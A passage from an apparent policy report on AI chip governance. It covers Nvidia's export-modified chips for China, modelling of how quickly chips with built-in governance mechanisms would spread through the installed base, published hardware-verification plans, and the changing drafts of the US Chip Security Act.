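The charge alone is 75 times the $60 million assumed for designing, verifying and making masks for an off-switch. If access to a large market depended on a governance feature, Nvidia could easily afford the engineering. The greater financial risk is that the rules change after a company builds a product to meet them. In a May 2026 filing, Nvidia warned investors that a product could face new controls by the time it was ready for market. A government that wanted chipmakers to invest in a governance feature would have to convince them that chips with it would stay legal for several years.

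According to the filing, offering degraded products to comply with US rules also caused Nvidia legal trouble in China. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators reached a preliminary finding that this discriminated against Chinese customers and violated a condition of their approval for Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

### Where the products stand in late 2026

After April 2025, engineering was no longer the main obstacle. The Trump administration reversed its halt on H20 sales about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It began granting licenses in August and expected at least 15 percent of the revenue in return. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had not put this revenue share into a regulation, and that Nvidia had meanwhile sold some H20 stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million.

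The licenses restored few H20 sales. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licenses, compared with $4.6 billion in the last quarter before the ban took full effect. By the time Nvidia had the licenses, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The United States next allowed exports of the H200 to China. Nvidia had designed this chip for the world market and did not have to modify it. The first license was granted in February 2026. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made it subject to a 25 percent tariff. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported a US official's statement that very few had reached China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance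 and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after China began approving imports case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US license but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Six months passed between the first license and the first reported deliveries of a chip that was already in mass production. Nvidia may have developed the H20 in less time.

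Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose quickly, reaching $2.4 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The cause may be political, since the United States had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

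The B30A apparently never reached the market. Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that it could not deliver a competitive data-center product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. It also mentioned a Chinese plan to set standards for computing performance per watt in data centers. Modified chips would have difficulty meeting such standards because US rules limit their performance.

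### What this implies for governance features

Some governance rules only require chipmakers to reduce a particular capability of a chip, and chipmakers could probably comply as quickly as Nvidia did with the A800. For example, a regulator could require slower links on chips sold to certain buyers, to make the chips less useful for large training runs. But a fixed limit applies to honest and dishonest customers alike, so slower links would hamper permitted training runs as much as forbidden ones.

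A feature that responds to what the owner does is harder to build than a fixed limit like the A800's. For the A800, engineers had to confirm that a known set of surplus links stayed off. To check an off-switch, they would have to confirm that no forged license, disturbance of the power supply or undiscovered design flaw could turn the chip on, and they can't list every possible attack.

An attacker also has more to gain from defeating an off-switch than from restoring the A800's full link speed, which would make its links 50 percent faster. Defeating an off-switch would turn a useless chip into a working one worth perhaps $30,000.

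Nvidia built a feature of this kind into the RTX 3060, a gaming card released in February 2021. The card roughly halved its own speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that bypassed it on most of the affected cards. A chipmaker can evidently add a limit on a particular workload quickly, but it is harder to keep owners from bypassing the limit when they have money at stake. A government would have far more resources for bypassing one than those miners had.

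Estimates for location checks show the same gap between months and years. Transformer cites an estimate that adding them through firmware could take as little as six months, because Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, while major changes to a chip's architecture would take two to three years. The export chips are evidence that Nvidia can quickly use what a die already contains, but they provide almost no evidence of how quickly it could add something new.

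The best argument that a security block could be added faster is that chipmakers have never tried to add one with billions of dollars at stake. Commercial pressure shortens schedules. Nvidia expected the Chinese market for AI accelerators to grow to nearly $50 billion, and for a fraction of that it could put several teams on the problem, test designs in parallel and pay suppliers for priority. The three-year estimate is for normal development. Caliptra, which took four years, is an even weaker guide because nobody's sales depended on finishing it.

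This argument has some force for the early stages, when companies can decide faster, hire more engineers and reuse blocks that others have tested. It is weaker for manufacturing, which money can't speed up much more than a legal mandate could. Pressure might also lead a company to ship a security block before testing it properly.

After the April 2025 rule restricted the H20, Jensen Huang told investors, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." Nvidia had a huge incentive to find a replacement, but 20 months later it still has none on the market. The US and Chinese governments' demands may explain this better than the difficulty of the engineering, so the H20 isn't good evidence that a new design would have been too slow.

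Commercial pressure can also work against a governance feature. Chinese customers wanted the A800, and Nvidia wanted to sell it to them. By contrast, Nvidia warned in a May 2026 filing that mandatory tracking or throttling could create vulnerabilities and reduce demand. Nvidia said that after US lawmakers proposed such features, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. A company that expects a feature to reduce sales has reason to delay it or make it as weak as the rule allows.

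Nvidia would have a strong reason to finish the feature quickly if it could not export its best chips without it. That could happen if Congress passes one of the bills on location trackers that Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) describes. Nvidia would still have little reason to make the feature harder to defeat than the law required, just as it had no reason to leave the H20 more than 1.3 percent below the limit. Regulators would therefore have to specify how well the feature must resist attack and pay someone other than Nvidia to test it.

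## How long new chips take to dominate the installed base

The chips that companies already own will matter less over time, mainly because the installed base is growing so fast that they become a small part of it. If every chip designer added a governance mechanism at the same time, the new chips would supply half of the world's AI computing power about nine months after they began shipping, at the current pace, and 90 percent after about two and a half years. Designing them would take years before that, and the old chips would still be in place after those two and a half years, unchanged by the new designs.

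### How fast the installed base is growing

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne relied on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's data-center GPUs had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every 10 months. Nvidia doesn't publish sales for each GPU model, so Epoch divided the company's revenue among the models in the same proportions as in a database of known AI clusters. It then subtracted the GPUs that had probably failed.

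The table shows how much of Nvidia's total computing power each generation supplied. Volta was the main data-center generation before Ampere.

| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 93% | 4% | – |
| Q2 2021 | 50% | 49% | – |
| Q4 2022 | 12% | 87% | – |
| Q1 2023 | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Q1 2024 | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| Q4 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Ampere and Hopper each supplied about half of the total a year after they first appeared in the data.

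Epoch's newer estimates also cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's accelerators and Huawei's Ascend chips. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as about 0.3.

| Published | What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
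|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia computing power in service | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| November 2026 | AI computing capacity | Latest year | 2.6× | About 9 months |

The January figure comes from Epoch AI's sales data, the October figure from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the November figure from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 3.3-fold rate includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The best current figure for the doubling time is nine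 months.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating, assuming that chips take a quarter to install. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to roughly 7 million sold by the end of 2024, which leaves about 13 million for 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will come to about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. That would be 2.6 times the total a year earlier, the same growth that Li reports.

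These figures are approximate. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, and its estimates for Amazon are the least certain. One useful check is Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch reports that its model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

### The share of governed computing power

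Let S be the computing power in service on the day that governed chips, meaning chips with the new mechanism built in, begin shipping. If the stock doubles every T months, it will be S × 2^(t/T) after t months. If nobody retires any chips, the original S is still part of that, so companies have added S × (2^(t/T) − 1). If a fraction f of the added computing power is governed, its share of the total is

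governed share = f × (1 − 2^(−t/T))

With T = 10 and f = 1, the share is 50 percent after 10 months, 75 percent after 20 and 90 percent after about 33. The last column of the table assumes that each chip is retired after exactly five years instead of lasting forever.

| Doubling time | Months to 50% | Months to 75% | Months to 90% | Months to 90% with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
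| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 30 | 29 |
| 10 months | 10 | 20 | 33 | 31 |
| 18 months | 18 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 80 | 47 |

Retirement hardly affects how long new chips take to dominate when the stock is growing quickly. If the stock doubles every nine months, half of the computing power in service when the new chips launch is less than nine months old, so very little of it reaches the retirement age of five years within the next two and a half years. When growth is slow, the stock is older, and many old chips retire before the new ones overtake them. Retirement then shortens the time new chips take to reach 90 percent of installed computing power from 80 months to 47.

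The governed share can never exceed the fraction f. With f = 0.6, the limit is 60 percent, and with T = 10 the share takes 26 months to reach 50 percent, compared with 10 months if f = 1.

A mechanism found only in Nvidia chips would achieve an f of about 0.6. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 61 percent of the new computing power in Epoch AI's data, Google 20 percent, Amazon 10 percent, AMD 5 percent and Huawei 3 percent. Google's share has probably held up since then, because its TPU shipments grew about as fast as the whole market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts those shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier.

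If the four American designers all adopted the mechanism, the world average for f would be about 0.97. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. But if new data centers in China used only Chinese chips without the mechanism, f there would be zero, and the world average would be of almost no use to a government that cares mainly about China.

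### Old products that keep selling

The formula assumes a company switches to governed chips all at once, but Nvidia's last two transitions to a new generation each took about a year. This table shows the new generation's share of the computing power Nvidia sold each quarter, calculated from Epoch's estimates.

| Quarter of sales | Hopper, from Q3 2022 | Blackwell, from Q4 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 41% |
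| Second | 42% | 77% |
| Third | 70% | 87% |
| Fourth | 87% | 95% |
| Fifth | 92% | 97% (October only) |

If governed chips' share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over 12 months, each milestone after that comes a little over six months later than it would if all sales were governed from the start. With a nine-month doubling time, governed chips would reach 50 percent of the installed base after about 15 months and 90 percent after about 36. The delay is similar for every doubling time in the earlier table.

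Blackwell is a good test because Epoch's data cover roughly its first year. In late October 2025, Blackwell made up 56 percent of Nvidia's total sales since 2022, measured in H100-equivalents. That total had grown from about 3.5 million at the end of September 2024 to 11.4 million. Blackwell's share would have been 70 percent if Nvidia had sold nothing else in between, but it went on selling Hopper chips, including the H20 for China. Using Nvidia's own count of 3 million Blackwell GPUs raises the actual share to about 60 percent. Including chips sold before 2022 would lower it by only a point or two.

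The simple formula with T = 10 gives almost exactly 56 percent after 12 months, but this is a coincidence. The formula ignores the gradual changeover, which makes its answer too high, and assumes slower growth than Nvidia's sales actually had, which makes it too low. The two errors roughly canceled out here, but they might not next time.

A mechanism that several companies have to adopt would spread more slowly, since they release new chips at different times. If Nvidia started immediately and Google, Amazon and AMD followed a year later, the governed share after two years would be about 73 percent, compared with 81 percent if they all started together. Both figures use a nine-month doubling time and leave out the gradual changeover.

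Growth could also slow down. Petrie and Aarne doubted that it could continue at this rate past 2030, because AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defend a forecast that companies will add 43 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25.

If the higher forecast continues the current trend and every chip sold from January 2027 is governed, companies would add about 82 million H100-equivalents to the existing 53 million that year, and governed chips would make up 61 percent of the total by the end of it. If companies added only 25/43 as much, governed chips would make up 47 percent. Gerstner's number looks low, since Eliahou Ontiveros and his coauthors count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. However, they sell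 the data behind their forecast, and a finished building can still be short of chips.

### Chips, computing power and frontier training

Governed chips' share of all chips grows more slowly than their share of total computing power, because new chips are more powerful than older ones. After its first year, Blackwell made up 56 percent of the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022 but only 27 percent of the GPUs.

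This gap should persist. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, or about 17 months. If total computing power doubles every nine months, the number of chips doubles about every 19 months. After 30 months, governed chips would supply 90 percent of the computing power but make up only two-thirds of the chips. The two-thirds figure is the relevant one for tracing smuggled GPUs, which requires looking for individual chips.

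New chips come to dominate the capacity for running AI models faster than the standard measure, 8-bit computing power, suggests. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The estimate also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which have improved too. At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months, and governed chips would provide 90 percent of it after 18 months.

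Frontier training, the work of producing the most advanced models, could also switch to governed chips early. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers tend to train their biggest models in the newest and largest clusters, so a rule on the largest training runs would need governed chips only in those clusters.

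The leading developers' fleets are also growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power increased 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, doubling about every six months. If OpenAI kept growing at that pace and added only governed chips, those chips would supply 90 percent of its computing power within 20 months. Few companies could grow that fast for long, but OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026.

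These developers still use their old chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research portion went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that covered only the newest clusters would miss experiments run on older ones.

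It would also miss most of the world's AI computing. The five leading developers that Epoch tracks, including Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than 40 percent of the 16 million in operation.

### The old chips that remain

A chip generation's share of computing power can fall even while its total computing power grows. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, Ampere's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 87 to 21 percent, but the computing power of the Ampere chips in service rose by about 11 percent. Nvidia was still selling them for part of that time, and few had failed. Together they had the computing power of roughly 800,000 H100s.

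If every new chip had governance mechanisms built in from January 2027, the stock of chips without them would stop growing at about 53 million H100-equivalents. After two and a half years, it would be 10 percent of the total. But a secret project would need only 0.03 percent of that stock, or about 16,000 H100s, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

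The new chips also can't ship in January, because designers need time to add the mechanism. If the ungoverned stock doubles every nine months, a three-year delay lets it grow from 53 million to about 850 million H100-equivalents. The formula doesn't reflect this growth, since it gives the same percentages for any starting stock. O'Gara and colleagues argue that these long lead times mean research on hardware mechanisms can't be purely reactive, and the growth of the stock during the delay strengthens their argument.

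A retrofit could cover many of the remaining chips if a few companies cooperated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The other 29 percent belongs to many smaller owners, who would be harder to reach.

### How long old chips stay in service

GPUs can physically last for many years, although the evidence is thin. Epoch AI compares failure records from two systems. On a supercomputer with 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs, the average time between failures was 2.9 years per GPU. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one per GPU every nine years. Counting all unexpected failures, many of which involved other parts, shortens Meta's average to 5.7 years. A failure doesn't always destroy a GPU, so these figures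 probably understate how long GPUs last.

Epoch assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About 9 percent would then fail within three years and 25 percent within four. Using an average of three or nine years instead did not change Epoch's estimate of yearly growth.

Owners short of electricity might also retire working chips because newer ones do more computing per watt. Based on the chips' rated power, one megawatt can run A100s with the computing power of about 790 H100s, about 1,430 actual H100s, or B200s with the computing power of about 2,100 H100s. An owner who can't get more electricity could therefore increase output by a factor of 2.7 by replacing A100s with B200s, but by only about 1.5 by replacing H100s. The owner would also have to earn back the price of the new chips.

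Where power isn't scarce, running an old chip costs little. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and data centers use roughly twice as much power as their chips, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate assumed for the cost of lost GPU time, the price could fall by more than 90 percent and still cover the electricity. Staff and buildings add to the running costs, so the actual break-even price is higher than 14 cents.

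Demand for inference gives companies a reason to keep using old chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company short of computing power is unlikely to throw away a working H100 just because it is no longer the best chip for training.

The large cloud companies' accounts suggest that servers last five or six years. In 2025, Alphabet and CoreWeave spread the cost of their servers over six years, Microsoft over as many as six, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some servers from six years to five, citing faster AI development. These are accounting periods, and a company can keep using a server after its book value reaches zero.

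Critics think the depreciation schedules are too long. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused cloud companies of inflating their profits by spreading the expense of chips over too many years, given that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years. Depreciating a $30,000 GPU over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from $10,000 to $5,000. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that month that the company's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it has a strong interest in the chips holding their value.

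Prices give both sides some support. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis assumed that the price of a GPU model falls by 30 percent a year, because A100s and H100s seemed to sell for about half their original price two years after release. On a six-year depreciation schedule, a two-year-old GPU would still be on the books at 67 percent of its cost. The two values meet at 17 percent after about five years, after which the market price is higher. The 30 percent assumption may also be too steep. Epoch's later estimates show the average price of H100s and H200s falling by only about 17 percent from 2023 to 2025, although that average includes the H200, which is a better chip.

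It therefore seems realistic to expect a chip to stay in use for five or six years, even if it loses most of its value in the first three. For governance, how long the chip keeps working and who has it matter more than its value. A company that replaces its A100s may sell them, and the buyer could be much harder to identify than the original owner.

### Testing the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne conclude from Epoch's data that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. They don't say how small the old generation's share of computing power has to be by then. Volta supplied about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power 2.75 years after its successor, Ampere, launched and about 4 percent after 3.75 years, so their range is consistent with a threshold between about 4 and 11 percent. Petrie and Aarne then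 add 1 to 4 years to design the change into all leading accelerators, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work.

The replacement part of the estimate seems about right, judging by Nvidia's transition to Blackwell. The pre-Blackwell chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 come to roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia still accounts for about 60 percent of a total of 53 million at the end of 2026, those older chips will make up around 16 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, a little over two years after Blackwell started shipping. At the current growth rate, their share would fall to 11 percent about five months later, close to the 2.7-year mark.

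The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years assumed a doubling time of 10 months. With a doubling time of nine months, it falls to about 2.4 to 3.5 years. However, the low end of the design estimate should be higher, because a chip needs about 18 months to go from the end of logic design to volume production. If governed chips replace ungoverned ones gradually, as Blackwell replaced Hopper, that adds about half a year.

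| Component | Petrie and Aarne | Current growth | Growth slows to doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and start of production | 1–4 years | 1.5–4 years | 1.5–4 years |
| Gradual changeover | Not separate | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Old chips shrink to 11% or 4% | 2.7–3.9 years | 2.4–3.5 years | 3.8–4.5 years |
| Total | 3.7–7.9 years | 4.4–8 years | 5.8–9 years |

The last column assumes that chips retire after five years. Without those retirements, the old chips' share would take 6.4 to 9.3 years to fall as far.

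With newer data, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range stays almost the same, but the bottom rises by more than half a year. If chipmakers started work in December 2026 and growth continued at its current rate, governed chips would displace the old ones from frontier development between the spring of 2031 and the end of 2034. Design time accounts for most of the width of that range, and it is also the part of the timeline a government could shorten most by deciding early.

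## Plans that start with firmware and end with new chips

New chips may not displace the old ones until the 2030s, so several published plans start with what existing hardware can do and add stronger mechanisms later. Their timetables differ by years, mostly because the plans are designed for different opponents and their timetables run to different endpoints. The US Chip Security Act is the plan closest to becoming law. Software could satisfy its mandatory first stage, but its second stage has become weaker since the bill was introduced.

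### Three timetables

According to Ansari, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms. It would then take about 4 more years for enough chips to have them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

Four years is a cautious estimate for deployment at today's growth rate, since new chips would supply 90 percent of computing power after about two and a half years. If total computing power doubled only every two years, reaching that share would take about four years, assuming owners retired chips after five years, and more than six and a half if they retired none.

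*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024; reissued June 2025) sets out a plan for agreements between governments that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China. The plan can start without new technology. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras so that nobody could remove the chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate 1 to 3 years for added processors and enclosures, and 2 to 5 years for new chips, including the time for the new chips to saturate the stock in use. They think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it, which is slightly faster than Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years.

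Scher and Thiergart also describe a measure that could serve as an intermediate step between relying on inspectors and installing new hardware. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep its fast internal connections but have a very slow connection to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a model writes for its users, but not the gradients that groups of chips must exchange to train a large model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

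Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness, without giving dates: deployable now, near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. So is software that recognizes AI training from power use and network traffic. That software has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centers where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature.

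| Plan | Stages | Assumed start | Security level | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Development, 1.5–4 years; deployment, about 4 more | Chip firms begin development | Mechanisms built into the chip | Wide deployment after 5.5–8 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections at once; added processors and enclosures, 1–3 years; new chips, 2–5 years | Governments are already committed to an agreement | Resists well-funded states | New chips saturate the stock |
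| Ansari | Existing records and counters; then enclosed guarantee processors | No date | Cooperative companies first, evidence of tampering for treaties later | No separate estimate; uses CNAS's years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Retrofit, 2–4 years; new silicon, 1–4 years of design plus 2.7–3.9 of replacement | Serious work begins | Reveals tampering, or disables the chip in stricter versions | Old chips leave frontier development after 3.7–7.9 years |

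### Why the ranges differ

Scher and Thiergart write that remote location checks would need newly made chips or an added processor, while CSET and Nvidia treat them as a software task. They disagree largely because they assume different opponents. Both positions are reasonable, because a state might be able to extract the secret key from an H100, but most smugglers couldn't.

Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political support from the start. That support would shorten the wait for access to data centers and for chipmakers' cooperation, but it would do little to speed up manufacturing. Two years, the low estimate, looks too short for new chips to supply nearly all of the world's computing power. A chip whose logic is finished still needs about 18 months to reach volume production, which leaves six months to sell it. At the current pace, new chips would reach at most 37 percent of the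 world's computing power in that time. Two years could be enough only if chipmakers had already designed the mechanism, or if governments took many old chips out of use. Five years is more realistic, since it allows two and a half years for design and manufacturing and two and a half more to reach 90 percent.

Ansari takes the years from CNAS, so their matching figures are a single estimate, but Ansari uses them to make a different point. Hardware rules are feasible partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari expects this advantage to shrink over roughly the same period that the mechanisms need. If each stage had to wait for the previous one to finish, other countries might be able to make competitive chips without the strongest mechanisms before those mechanisms were ready. Scher and Thiergart's list of projects that have to start early similarly includes flexHEG,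 the tracking of existing chips, and data centers that both sides trust.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster. It concerns exported chips and has always had two stages: a requirement that takes effect soon and a study of what to require later.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on AI chips before export, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. A copy of the text on congress.wiki shows the same deadline for a requirement to report diverted chips and attempted tampering. Commerce would then study stronger measures.

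The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July of that year, extended both 180-day deadlines to one year. It also removed from the study ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, the parts of the bill closest to flexHEG and the off-switch. The draft made clear that the Act did not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware-based location checks. An amendment text from U.S. House of Representatives (2025), dated August 29, kept the one-year deadline.

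The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require exported chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose among about four options, including on-site audits.

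In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that Commerce identify mechanisms, analyze their costs and report to Congress before any requirement took effect. The requirement would then apply only to the extent that it was consistent with the report's recommendations.

| Version | Required in the first stage | Deadline after enactment | Studied for the second stage |
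|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification before export; reports of diversion | 180 days | Tamper protection, workload verification, changes to illegally acquired chips |
| July 2025 | Location verification before export; reports of diversion | One year | Tamper protection and other ways to prevent misuse; report within one year, and any measures Commerce finds appropriate become mandatory within two years of the study |
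| March 2026 | A mechanism that shows whether a chip was diverted | One year | Later requirements, with longer deadlines |
| June 2026 | The same, consistent with Commerce's own recommendations | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year | Tamper protection and other improvements; study within two years, after which Commerce may require them within two more |

The June timetable gives Commerce more time to write its first report than the original bill gave it to impose the requirement. If the amendment became law on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of December. A mandatory second stage could take until the end of 2030, or might never happen, because "shall" in the July 2025 draft had become "may" by June 2026.

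The June text also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China has received about 10 percent, some of it from Chinese chipmakers. The requirement would therefore cover little more than a fifth of new computing power. That is enough for a law against smuggling, but it would be a weak basis for a rule on large training runs, most of which happen in American data centers.

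The requirement covers chips already abroad only if someone re-exports them or transfers them within a country. Commerce could still check where chips exported earlier are and keep a record of their locations and users. This would help with the problem CSET identified, that nobody keeps a full list of where chips are supposed to be.

### Whether 180 days was realistic

A 180-day deadline is plausible for chips that already hold the keys they need, such as the H100 and its successors. Transformer estimated that adding location checks through firmware would take about six months, and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available about five months after announcing it. Because the Act applies at export, Nvidia or its suppliers could install the firmware on new chips before shipping them.

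However, six months of engineering would have used up the 180 days. Nvidia would have had to start on the day the law passed, before Commerce had decided what counted as a valid check or who would run the landmark servers. The June text gives Commerce 60 days between its report and the proposed rule, then about 95 days to collect comments and write the final rule. The original deadline would have worked only if Commerce had accepted a tool that was nearly finished, or if Nvidia had started early.

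The 180-day deadline was unrealistic for a change to the chip's architecture. Even if engineers had finished the logic on the day of enactment, volume production would start about a year after the deadline.

Since July 2025, all the drafts have avoided this problem by requiring only techniques that are feasible on the day the law is enacted, so nobody has to invent anything to comply with the first stage. But better techniques developed during the following year wouldn't have to be included, which makes the one-year deadline look generous. Six months for the rule and six for the firmware would be tight, but the two can overlap. Nvidia can work on signing replies to pings, which most versions of the rule would need, while Commerce decides how accurate the check has to be.

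### Objections from industry and the supporters' reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected mainly that the technology was untested and might be infeasible. The bill's supporters answer that the present system is failing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling on this scale without location verification. At $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 GPUs, far more than inspectors could trace one at a time.

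This is a strong case for trying something new, but it doesn't answer the complaint about testing. The June amendment partly does, by requiring Commerce to consult chip companies and security experts, allowing different mechanisms for different regions, and letting Commerce waive the rules if they burden American companies too much. Commerce would have to explain any waiver to Congress 30 days in advance, with figures. A short trial on chips whose owners had permission to cheat would answer the complaint better than consultation, and could fit into the 210 days before the report.

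Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the bill is too lenient. She objects that it requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knows the date could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at random or on short notice. Commerce could easily do the same by requiring surprise visits in its rule, without changing the law. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and wants Commerce to treat them as upper limits.

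### Where the bill stands

The Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add it to their version along with two other bills on chip exports, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which also reports significant opposition from the tech industry. China's government condemned the move, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

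The full House had passed its own defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A month later, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described the chip security requirements as part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's bill.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the package within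 days. Faisal summarizes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

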